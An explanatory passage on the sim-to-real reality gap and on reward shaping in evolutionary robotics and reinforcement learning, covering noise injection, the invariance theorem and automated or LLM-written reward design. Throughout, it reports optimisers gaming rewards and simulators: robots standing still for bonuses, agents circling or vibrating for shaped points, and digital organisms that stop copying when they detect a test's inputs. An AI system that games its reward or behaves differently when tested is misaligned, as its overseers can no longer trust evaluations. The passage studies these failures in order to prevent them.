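Even a simulator without bugs only approximates the robot. The *reality gap* is the loss of performance when a controller optimised in simulation runs on the physical robot. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) measured it on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two parameters determined the whole gait, and the fitness was the distance walked in ten seconds.

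Over ten runs, the winners covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm on the robot, so some winners transferred far better than others. The researchers then tested 5,500 settings in the simulator and another 5,500 on the real robot, enough to map both fitness landscapes. The simulated landscape had four main peaks, while the real one had only one important peak. Only a small region had high fitness in both.

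Mouret and colleagues trace the difference mainly to slipping feet, which the contact model could not reproduce in enough detail, and to unstable gaits, in which small errors grow. Selection favours such gaits whenever the error happens to lengthen the walk. The simulator was still adequate for many settings, which exceeded 900 mm in both maps, about as good as a hand-tuned gait.

Running every trial on the robot would remove the gap, but in the original Khepera experiment this took 39 minutes per generation. Most remedies therefore keep the simulator and try to stop the search from relying on the simulator's inaccuracies.

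### Noise on unreliable features

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much randomness a simulator should contain. They built a simulated Khepera from measurements of the real one and evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for approaching a lamp. The sensors and motors had no noise, the noise measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. Each combination had five runs, for a total of thirty, and each run made 1,000 evaluations. The researchers then ran the controllers on the real robot and marked the match between simulated and real behaviour out of 10:

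| Noise in the simulator | Match, avoiding obstacles | Match, approaching the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each cell has only five runs, but individual controllers show what went wrong at the extremes. One controller, evolved without noise, turned exactly ninety degrees each time in simulation and circled the room indefinitely. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on the side where its controller ignored the sensors.

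A controller evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason, because it had come to depend on the simulator's extra noise. When the robot faced the lamp, the light on its two sensors was just too weak to drive the wheels forward. In the simulator, the extra noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot advanced. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

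Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a more selective use of randomness. The engineer chooses a *base set*, the few interactions between robot and surroundings that the task requires, and models those with reasonable care. Everything else in the simulator is an *implementation aspect*, a detail that exists only because the program needs some value there. The simulator changes these details at random from one trial to the next, so a controller that scores well in every trial cannot be relying on them.

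For instance, the engineer may know only that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 in a given situation, but the simulator has to return a specific value. If it always returns 7, a controller can evolve that works only with 7, so Jakobi varies how the simulator generates values within the range. He reports that crude simulators built this way produced robust controllers for two real robots, a Khepera with a simple memory task and a gantry robot that had to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle.

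The method needs several trials for each genome, and the engineer has to recognise the implementation aspects, which Jakobi admits can be hard to spot. Mouret and colleagues object that he gives no general procedure for choosing what to randomise, and that it is hard to know how to add noise for legged robots. Random starting positions would make the fixed route through the thin wall unreliable, but sensor noise would not remove the free energy in Sims's simulator, which is available in every trial.

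An exploit that works in only some trials can also survive if fitness is averaged across trials, just as a path memorised for one Wankelmut row can win on the mean of two. Lehman and colleagues describe a real case outside robotics, in which Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent in a separate test, and the organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's fixed inputs. Certain tasks sped up copying, and after he randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time, so some escaped deletion.

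### Predicted transfer as a second objective

Mouret and colleagues estimate where the simulator can be trusted, without changing the simulator itself. Their *transferability function* takes a description of a simulated behaviour and predicts how closely the real robot would match that behaviour. For the quadruped, the description was the distance covered, the body's average height and the final heading. The algorithm maximises two objectives, simulated fitness and predicted transferability.

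Every 20 generations, the researchers ran the controller most different from the rest of the population on the real robot and recorded the mismatch between its real and simulated trajectories. They predicted the mismatch for an untested controller by averaging the recorded mismatches, giving more weight to those from nearby behaviours. For example, if the weight is the inverse square of the distance, a controller at distance 1 from a behaviour with a mismatch of 1, and at distance 3 from one with a mismatch of 9, has a predicted mismatch of (1 + 9/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 1.8.

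With a population of 40 over 200 generations, the method needed about ten tests on the robot. The resulting gaits went significantly further in reality than those from any alternative the researchers tried, including direct optimisation on the robot with 20 tests, and simulation followed by ten steps of local adjustment. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports distances of 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. The best possible gait covered about 1.5 m in either, so getting a gait that worked meant losing over a quarter of the achievable distance.

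It also needs a physical robot and a way to track its movement, so it can't be used for purely virtual creatures like the one in Tsukuba. With a physical robot, a flying gait should be easy to reject, because its average height alone would be enough to identify it once a test had exposed the mismatch. But the second objective measures only whether simulation and reality agree. A parked robot stays parked in both, so it transfers perfectly. An objective that rewards parking in simulation will also reward it on the real floor.

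The same scheme can work without hardware if a large set of test environments stands in for reality and a small set stands in for the simulator. A good score in one or a few environments does not guarantee a good score in others. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Pinville, Koos and colleagues, addresses this problem.

### Controllers built from a few modules

Mauro Birattari's group in Brussels treats the reality gap as a form of overfitting. A flexible controller can fit the quirks of a simulator, much as a flexible curve can fit the noise in measurements. The group's AutoMoDe method, published in 2014, therefore restricts what the search can build. The designers write a few modules, such as moving towards a light, moving away from neighbours or stopping, and a few conditions for switching between them, such as the colour of the floor. The search picks up to four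 modules, connects them and tunes a few numbers in each.

The group compared this modular approach with evolved neural networks on swarms of small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place or forage. The networks did better in simulation but worse than the modular controllers on the real robots. But the modular search can't produce behaviours outside its modules, even useful ones, and somebody has to write modules that suit the robot.

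A controller with few parameters can still fail to transfer from simulation to a real robot. The quadruped's had only two, yet its simulated winners lost two-thirds of their distance on the real robot, because some settings produced gaits that depended on slipping feet. A modular controller is protected because each module behaves much the same in simulation and on the real robot, but this doesn't protect against a bad fitness formula. If standing still scores well, a search with a stopping module can select it immediately.

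### Fast parallel simulators

Much recent work trains walking robots by reinforcement learning in simulators that run many trials at once on graphics processors. *Booster Gym* (2025), a training system for humanoid robots, uses one of these simulators, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, and notes that its physics engine estimates contact forces less accurately. The failures of Cheney's robots and the quadruped involved errors in contact forces, and faster trials allow a more thorough search for such errors.

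The *Booster Gym* team checks its trained policies in two other simulators, MuJoCo and Webots. A gait that depends on one engine's contact errors will probably fail in another. But the team has to model the robot in each simulator, and the check won't reveal a mistake that all the models share, such as a wrong mass for the lower leg. The second simulator also has faults. In the hide-and-seek game, which ran in MuJoCo, agents could push themselves along when they weren't touching the ground, so seekers stood on boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter. Hiders forced ramps out through the wall by pressing them into a corner at an angle.

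Researchers can also check directly whether the recorded motion obeys the laws of physics. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, use relations that must hold throughout a run, such as the fixed length of a link or, without motors and friction, constant energy. They planted fifteen faults in simulators and, with noise-free observations, identified the violated relation in all fifteen cases. They found no change in the physics across 350 pairs of simulator releases, but did find an out-of-date position reading in one environment and accumulated integration error in another.

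Engineers use ordinary test runs to find faults in the simulator rather than controllers that exploit them, and these runs may never reveal a fault that appears only under rapid twitching. An engineer would have to check the winning controller's trajectory. An energy check would catch a simulated swimmer that gained more energy than its joints supplied, but it would miss a robot that passes through a thin wall between time steps, because the simulator never registers contact and so applies no force.

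## Reward shaping and when it changes the task

An accurate simulator does not help a search when every candidate gets the same score, for example when all the robots in the first generation score 0 at crossing a room. Duarte et al. (2015) note that such a population may drift and never start to improve. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because a learner that never reaches the goal has no reward to learn from.

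Reward shaping is the usual remedy, but rewarding partial progress can change which behaviour scores best. This happened with the Wankelmut agents that waited just short of a threshold.

### Paying for approach but not charging for retreat

A robot starts 10 m from its goal and earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. If it drives straight to the goal, it earns 10 points. If it moves 3 m closer and 3 m back five times, it earns 15 points and ends where it started. At 1 m/s, moving back and forth earns an average of half a point per second for as long as the trial lasts, so it earns more than driving straight to the goal after about 20 seconds.

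A bonus for arriving doesn't remove the incentive to shuttle back and forth, however large the bonus is. In a 60-second trial that ends on arrival, a robot that drives straight to the goal earns 10 points plus the bonus, while one that shuttles eight times first earns 34 plus the bonus. A small penalty for retreating doesn't remove the incentive either. At 0.9 points per metre, the robot still gains 0.3 points each time it retreats 3 m and drives forward again.

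*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a learning agent that had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the researchers rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point. A bicycle can't easily reverse, so the agent circled instead of shuttling back and forth. If the goal is far away and each metre of approach earns a point, a circle with a radius of 20 m earns about 40 points on the inward half of every lap and loses none on the outward half.

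The other classic case comes from David Andre and Astro Teller, who evolved football-playing programs. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports it alongside the bicycle case. Goals are rare in football, so the designers also rewarded the player for touching the ball. The player stayed next to the ball and "vibrated", touching it repeatedly without trying to score. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), the accumulated reward for touches outweighed the reward for scoring, and the two are hard to balance.

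Suppose a goal earns 100 points and a touch earns 1. A player that vibrates against the ball, touching it five times a second, earns 300 points in a minute, as much as three goals. Cutting the touch reward to 0.1 reduces this to 30, so scoring once is now better than vibrating. But a player that has not yet learned to score still earns more by vibrating than by kicking the ball away and missing, so selection still works against the early kicks that could lead to scoring.

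### Rewarding differences in potential

Ng and colleagues traced faults of this kind to the form of the added reward. In the form they recommend, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the *shaping potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, a point two steps away counts as 0.81. The shaping potential only adds to the robot's score, unlike the artificial potential field of a robot controller, which moves the robot.

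For the robot 10 m from its goal, suppose γ is 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the goal. F is then the old distance minus the new one, so the robot gains 1 point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses 1 for each metre it moves away. It still earns 10 points by taking the direct route, but the five trips in and out earn it a net total of zero.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over three steps, with each later reward discounted, the extra rewards add up to

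(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over T steps, the sum is therefore

total extra reward = γᵀ × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps, so the robot can't collect more by going in a loop.

The γ in front of Φ(s′) is easy to leave out. Suppose a learner discounts at 0.9 but the designer rewards the plain difference in potential. If the robot moves 3 m closer on one step and 3 m away on the next, the round trip earns a discounted reward of 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, so the robot can again gain reward by shuttling back and forth.

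### The invariance theorem

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it, and vice versa. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, goes through the proof. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected total reward after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this total into the next reward R and the best that can follow:

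Q(s, a) = E[R + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over the possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ × max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward, and Q − Φ solves it. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. It also lowers the value of every policy in s by Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

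The theorem, as Klassen states it, requires finitely many states, a Φ that depends only on the state, and a γ that is either below 1 or equal to 1 in a task that always ends. A task always ends if every policy, from every starting state, eventually reaches a final state in which no more reward is available. When γ equals 1, the subtraction of Φ(s) is exact only if Φ is zero in that final state.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. An extra reward of another form can still be harmless in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

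The designer still has to find a useful Φ. The ideal Φ gives the highest total reward obtainable from each state, which would make learning easy, but knowing it amounts to knowing the solution. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates of it in simple grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross a square grid from corner to corner and lost 1 point for each step. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of remaining moves, divided by 0.8. On a 10 by 10 grid, the start is 18 moves away from the goal, so its potential is −22.5.

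A second grid contained numbered flags that the agent had to pick up in order before reaching the goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated journey length in steps. For a 40-step journey, each flag was worth 8 points, and the agent could not collect those points twice because the state recorded which flags it already had. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and subgoals substantially reduced learning time.

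### What reaches an evolutionary algorithm

The extra rewards given during a trial largely cancel out in the total that an evolutionary algorithm receives. If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of every trial and all candidates start in the same place, shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to every total, however well the controller performs.

For the robot 10 m from its goal, Φ(s₀) is −10 and the constant is 10. A robot that stops 1 m short earns 9 points on the way, then 1 more when the trial ends and its potential rises from −1 to 0. A robot that never moves earns all 10 points at the end, when its potential rises from −10 to 0. Eighty controllers that tied on 0 now tie on 10, so selection by rank still can't distinguish between them.

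Roulette-wheel selection, which picks controllers with probability proportional to their scores, does worse with shaping than without it. If one of the 80 controllers reaches the goal and earns a point for it, then without shaping it has the only positive score, and the algorithm picks it every time. With shaping, it scores 11 and the other 79 score 10 each. Its chance of being picked falls to 11/801, or 1.4 per cent, barely above the 1.25 per cent of a random draw.

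A reinforcement learner can benefit from the same rewards because it learns from individual steps. It gets a point as soon as it moves a metre closer, long before the trial ends and the total evens out. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several learning algorithms, adding these rewards is like starting with Φ as the initial estimate of each state's value. An evolutionary algorithm that compares only totals keeps no such estimates. But the two methods can be combined. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) cites work in which a genetic algorithm tuned the shaping weights for a reinforcement learner.

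The constant is the same for all candidates only if their starting points match. With random starts, a robot that starts 12 m away gets 2 points more than one that starts 10 m away, whatever either of them does. Running every candidate from the same set of starting points avoids this.

Copying a shaped reward from reinforcement-learning code into a fitness function can again favour a robot that stays parked. Suppose F uses γ = 0.99, but the fitness function adds up the rewards without discounting them. A robot that stands 10 m from the goal then earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points per step, or 100 points over 1,000 steps. A robot that drives to the goal from the same spot at 0.1 m per step earns about 15 points on the way and nothing after it arrives. The potentials cancel only if the sum discounts later rewards by the same γ.

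### Trials that stop before the potential reaches zero

Most evolutionary trials end after a fixed time, wherever the robot is. If the designer leaves the potential at its ordinary value in the final state, shaping adds Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the undiscounted total. For the robot that starts 10 m from its goal, this is 10 minus the final distance. The motionless robot now gets 0 and the one that stops 1 m short gets 9, so selection can favour the one that gets closer.

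But the extra reward is now a fitness term for final distance, with the usual weaknesses of a proxy. Whether it misspecifies the objective depends on where successful robots end up. If success means standing at the goal and earns 1 extra point, every success scores 11 and no failure can score more than 10. The shaping then reorders only the failures, though it can still favour a robot stuck in a dead end near the goal over one that finished farther away.

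Suppose instead that the robot must touch the goal and return to its starting point. A perfect robot earns 1 point for the task and 0 for final distance, while one that drives to the goal and stays there fails the task but earns 10 points. The Wankelmut reward for final position likewise depended on where the agent was when time ran out.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this problem also breaks the invariance theorem for reinforcement learners whose trials can end in more than one state. In his example, an agent chooses between a final state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting potential is 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaped totals are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward. Shaping reverses the correct order for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

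Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but he rejects that remedy in this paper because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. Instead, the potential must be zero wherever a trial stops, including when it reaches a time limit. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in trials that pass through it and continue.

When γ is below 1, the final potential adds less to the total the longer the trial lasts. At γ = 0.99, a final potential of 10 adds 3.7 after 100 steps but only 0.0004 after 1,000. An undiscounted fitness function includes the final potential in full, however long the trial lasts.

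### Aids to search and changes to the goal

Setting the final potential to zero preserves the ranking of the candidates, but selection by rank can gain from shaping only if the ranking changes. Evolutionary roboticists therefore need a weaker requirement than an unchanged ranking. In *Beyond black-box optimization*, Doncieux and Mouret divide additions to selection into *process helpers* and *goal refiners*. *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics* (Doncieux, 2014) defines a process helper as an addition meant to make the search more efficient without moving the optimum of the fitness function, and a goal refiner as one meant to move the optimum by adding requirements.

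The final-distance term is a process helper when success means standing at the goal, because the best robots remain the best. If the robot also has to come back, the term changes the task. The definitions depend on the designer's intent, so somebody still has to check what the added term does. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded approaching the goal to help the search, but this reward made circling worthwhile.

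A process helper that leaves the optimum unchanged may still change how the candidates below it are ranked. This matters when a search stops early, because it then returns one of those candidates. Such a search could return the near miss in the dead end.

Doncieux classifies a reward for behaving differently from the rest of the population as a process helper. He classifies predicted transferability, which Mouret and colleagues used for their quadruped, as a goal refiner because it requires a gait to work on the real robot as well as in simulation. Neither requires knowing how to solve the task. He keeps both as separate objectives instead of adding them to the fitness.

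He did the same with a shaping reward for a simulated robot that collects balls and drops them in a basket. From an earlier task, he recorded the situations that the best robot and its ancestors had encountered, and the average reward of the runs in which each situation occurred. In the new arena, a robot that had not yet delivered a ball still got credit for reaching a situation that had often led to success. The search maximised three objectives: the number of balls delivered, the difference in behaviour and this credit.

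With this arrangement, the engineer doesn't have to decide how much a promising situation is worth relative to a ball. A robot with plenty of credit and no balls can stay in the population if no other candidate dominates it, but it can never count as better than a robot that has collected more balls. The engineer can choose the winner by the number of balls alone.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

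The standard rewards for simulated walking robots include many terms that are not potential-based. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2019) tested whether such a reward works equally well for OpenAI-ES, an evolution strategy, and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learner that improves a single policy in small steps. The study used five robots from the PyBullet simulator and ran each experiment ten times.

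PyBullet's own reward was designed for reinforcement learning. It adds up speed towards the destination, a bonus for every step spent upright, and penalties for electricity, motor effort, joints at their limits and falling. The bonus was 2 points for the humanoid and 1 for the other robots. With this reward, OpenAI-ES scored higher than PPO on every robot except the humanoid.

Measured by distance travelled, however, the PPO robots were much better at walking to the destination. In most runs, the evolved hopper, half-cheetah, walker and ant had found a posture in which they could stand still, collecting the bonus and avoiding the penalties. The evolved humanoid moved on the spot to delay falling.

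These scores ranked robots that barely moved above robots that walked, so the objective was misspecified if the goal was walking. PPO's search may also have been inadequate. Pagliuca and colleagues call standing still a sub-optimal strategy, which implies that a robot that walked better than those PPO found would have scored higher than the robots that barely moved.

A simplified trial shows how a bonus of 1 point per step for staying upright can trap the search. Over 1,000 steps, a robot that stands still earns about 1,000 points. One that earns 2 points per step for speed by lunging forward, but falls after 50 steps, earns 50 × (2 + 1) − 1 = 149 before the energy penalty. If the reward is for speed alone, the lunging robot earns 100 points and the standing one earns none, so selection can build on the lunge. The robot receives the upright bonus at every step for being in the same state,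 whereas a potential-based reward would reward only a change of state, apart from a small correction for discounting.

Pagliuca and colleagues next designed rewards for the evolution strategy OpenAI-ES, adding a term only when the evolved robots misbehaved. The table shows average scores with these new rewards. Scores for different robots are not comparable because the rewards differ between robots.

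| Robot | Motorised joints | Terms in the new reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | Speed | 2,293 |
| Walker | 6 | Speed | 1,232 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | Speed, penalty for joints at their limits | 2,571 |
| Ant | 8 | As half-cheetah, plus an upright bonus of 0.01 and a small penalty for motor effort | 1,422 |
| Humanoid | 17 | As ant, with the bonus raised to 0.75, plus penalties for forcing joints past their limits and for facing away from the target | 1,867 |

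The ant's bonus shows how much the size of a shaping term matters. Without any bonus or effort penalty, some ants slid forward and fell, or stayed still. With a bonus of 0.01 points per step, standing for a whole trial earns only 10 points, so walking still scores higher.

The humanoid was penalised for forcing its joints because it had exploited the simulator by doing so. It pushed its joints past their limits for several steps, and the simulator applied an opposing force. The robot then reversed its motors so that both forces acted in the same direction, which launched it towards the target in an unrealistic jump before it fell.

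Even a reward that suits the algorithm may work only with the right search settings. The humanoid scored 1,867 with a population of 500 but only 181 with a population of 200, although both runs used the same total number of simulation steps.

PPO performed much worse with the new rewards than with the original ones on every robot except the humanoid. The hopper and the walker never improved. The half-cheetah and the ant improved at first, then travelled shorter and shorter distances as training continued.

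Pagliuca and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two algorithms explore. PPO tries new behaviour by randomising the robot's actions during a trial, so the robot has to learn not to fall before it can learn to walk. A large upright bonus helps with that, and the randomness makes it hard for the robot to settle into a motionless pose. OpenAI-ES varies the network's weights between trials and adds very little noise to the actions. Its robots can learn to walk directly, but they can also hold a pose for a whole trial if the bonus makes it worthwhile. The humanoid result fits this explanation, since the humanoid's new reward kept a fairly large bonus. However, the researchers present the explanation as a hypothesis, and they compared only one algorithm of each type.

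## Evolving the reward function itself

Pagliuca and colleagues revised their rewards by hand whenever the evolved robots misbehaved. A program can also revise the reward, using two nested searches. The outer search proposes a reward function r, the inner search trains a policy π_r on it, and an outer score M measures how well the finished policy performs. The outer search looks for the r that maximises M(π_r).

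The reward r has to guide the learner step by step, while M only has to compare finished policies, so M can simply be 1 for arriving and 0 for not arriving. In the line example, suppose the outer search chooses only the clearance weight c, and the learner finds the policy that maximises r for each weight. With c = 0.5 the robot drives to the goal, and with c = 2 it stays parked. These policies score 1 and 0 on M, so the outer search keeps c = 0.5.

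The outer search chooses c, but the engineer still has to choose M and the room in which it is measured, and either can be misspecified. If M is the old formula with a clearance weight of 2, the robot at the goal scores 2 and the parked one scores 12, so the outer search returns a reward that trains robots to park. If M is the arrival score, it fails to test obstacle avoidance when nothing is in the robot's way, because a robot with no repulsion then gets full marks.

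Evolving the reward function also takes a lot of computation, since judging one reward requires a whole training run. According to Bai and colleagues, some methods retrain the learner from scratch in every generation, which discards what earlier policies learned, while others pass the trained network on. Passing it on takes less computation, but a policy's score then reflects every reward its ancestors trained on, so it is weaker evidence about the latest reward.

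### A reward for drinking

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, present the arrangement as a theory of animal rewards, with reproductive success as the outer score. Their simulated agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ended its hunger for one step. Drinking ended its thirst, which returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and the agent could not eat while thirsty. Fitness was the number of steps without hunger in a lifetime of 75,000 steps, so drinking did not add to it directly.

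Each reward function in this experiment consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tested all 3,240 candidate functions instead of using a genetic algorithm. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. Agents trained on it gained more fitness than agents trained on any reward function that depended on hunger alone.

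The best reward therefore penalised thirst, which fitness ignores. Only a narrow range of penalties improved fitness, and the best was 0.04, the difference between the first two numbers. Other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for far more of its life but lowered its fitness. Those agents were exploiting their rewards, which the search could reject because it scored rewards by fitness.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues use the term "optimal reward problem" for choosing what reward to build into an agent. They treat a good choice as a way to make up for the agent's limited computing resources. An agent that could work out the best policy for any reward would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's own objective.

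### Designers as the outer search

People usually search for a reward function by hand. They write a reward, train a policy, look at the result, and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of the 24 experts surveyed had designed their latest reward function this way.

The researchers then asked 30 reinforcement-learning practitioners to train the best agent they could on a version of the food-and-water task, with trials of 200 steps. Each participant chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers in the reward. Success again meant more steps without hunger. Even on this small grid, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the task.

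Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to experts rating how good each situation was, whereas the learner adds the ratings up over time. Suppose that food and water are six steps apart and that thirst always returns ten steps after a drink. An agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back. The round trip takes 17 steps, of which the agent spends 7 only hungry, 4 satisfied and 6 both hungry and thirsty. A designer might reasonably rate these situations at 0.5, 1 and −1. The round trip then earns 3.5 + 4 − 6 = 1.5 points, while an agent that stays at the water earns about 8.5 in the same time and never eats. With the reward values Singh and colleagues found, the round trip earns about 1.6 and staying at the water loses about 0.2.

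The study also found that 68 per cent of participants had overfitted their reward. A reward is *overfit* to one learning set-up if another reward does worse in that set-up but better across a wider range of set-ups. This differs from misspecification because an overfit reward may rank the right policy first and still be of little use to any learner except the one it was tuned on.

To see how common overfitting is, the researchers scored 5,196 reward functions under different discount factors and learning rates, and also compared several learning algorithms. When they ranked the rewards by how well the resulting agents did the task, the rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated. PyBullet's walking reward, which worked for PPO but led evolved robots to stand still, fits this pattern. An automated search for rewards can have the same problem, because M(π_r) depends on both the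 learner and the reward.

### Evolved weights for navigation

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, automated the outer search for a wheeled robot that had to reach a nearby goal indoors. They listed six reward terms, and CMA-ES searched for the weights. The outer score was the probability of reaching the goal. The search trained 1,000 agents, a hundred at a time, for 5 million steps each, which took 12 days. It found these weights:

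| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Each time step | −0.446 |
| Each metre from the goal, per step | −0.333 |
| Collision | −0.120 |
| Each radian per second of turning, per step | −0.153 |
| Each metre from the nearest obstacle, per step | +0.671 |
| Reaching the goal | +16.081 |

A person would be unlikely to write this reward function. The penalty for a collision is about a quarter of the penalty for one time step. Clearance has twice the weight of distance to the goal, almost exactly the ratio that produced the parked robot. If the clearance term has no upper limit, a robot parked at the start of the line earns −0.446 − 3.33 + 7.381 = 3.6 points per step, or about 1,800 over a 500-step training episode. Driving to the goal at 1 m/s earns about 110, including the bonus, if the episode ends on arrival.

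The same weights worked in the office floor plan used for training. With the goal 5 m away and a wall 1 m away, standing still loses 1.4 points per step. Standing still earns points only when the nearest obstacle is more than about 3.1 m away, which is uncommon in corridors and small rooms. An outer score measured in such a building is unlikely to reveal the fault, though one measured in a large empty hall might.

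In the training building, the automatically tuned agent scored 0.90 on reaching the goal and the hand-tuned agent scored 0.54. In three unfamiliar buildings the gap was much smaller, 89 per cent against 86.5. The hand-tuned agent also "twirled", alternating between forward and reverse, although its laser scanner did not cover the area behind it. A second set of agents, trained to follow long paths, succeeded in 98.7 per cent of trials in the new buildings with automatic tuning and 88.3 per cent with hand tuning.

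The outer score for path following was the share of waypoints that the robot came within a certain radius of, and the search tuned that radius. It could therefore raise the score without changing how the robot drove. A robot that passes every waypoint at a distance of 0.5 m scores 0 with a radius of 0.4 m and 1 with a radius of 0.6 m. The search settled on 0.37 m, so it does not seem to have raised its score this way. Chiang and colleagues defend the tuned radius as giving credit for what is feasible on a particular robot.

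After the program had found a reward, it searched for the best neural network size and judged agents by that same reward, so the proxy became the outer score. Booth and colleagues give another reason to avoid this order: a reward tuned to one network may not suit the next, so searching for both together could do better.

### Language models that write the reward

Tuning weights limits the outer search to terms that the designer has thought of. *Eureka* (2023) instead used the language model GPT-4 to write each reward function as a short program. The system trained policies on the candidate programs, scored them on the task, and returned the results to the model, which wrote the next generation. According to Kumar's summary in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), the rewards reached the level of human experts in 83 per cent of 29 simulated environments.

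*Eureka* (2023) reports that most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones and still led to better policies. An engineer therefore can't check such a reward by comparing it with what an expert would write. The evidence in its favour is the outer score, so any error in that score directly affects which reward is chosen. Removing feedback on the course of training lowered the average normalised score on one group of tasks by 28.6 per cent.

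Some goals, such as good driving, are hard to score with a formula. *REvolve* (2024) uses GPT-4 to mutate and recombine reward functions written as code, and computes their fitness from human feedback. The designer therefore doesn't have to define good driving, but a fault that the human judges overlook does not lower a reward function's fitness.

### Three stages of checking

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, tackle the cost of training a policy for every candidate. Their task is crowd navigation. A simulated robot crosses a square 12 m wide, among up to 20 moving people. An openly available language model, gpt-oss-120b, writes and revises a population of eight reward programs, which go through three increasingly expensive stages:

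| Stage | What judges a reward | Training per candidate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Agreement with written rules on recorded trajectories | None | 10 |
| II | Results of a small policy in 50 short episodes | 8,000 steps | 16 |
| III | Results of a full policy in 500 episodes | 10 million steps | 3 |

Stage I uses 100 recorded scenes, each with ten different robot trajectories. At every moment, the rules rank the ten trajectories, giving priority to success, then progress, then collisions. The candidate reward ranks them by the points each has accumulated. The stage's score is the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which for n trajectories without ties is

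ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation between the reward's ranking of trajectories and the rules' ranking is 1 when they agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose one trajectory reaches the goal, one gains 6 m by cutting across a pedestrian's path, one gains 5 m by passing behind the pedestrian, and one collides. The rules rank them in that order. A reward that counts only arrival, progress and collisions produces the same ranking and scores 1. If a reward that also favours consideration for pedestrians puts the robot that passed behind the pedestrian second, two trajectories each shift by one rank, and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Rules of this kind would therefore select against consideration for pedestrians whenever it reduces progress.

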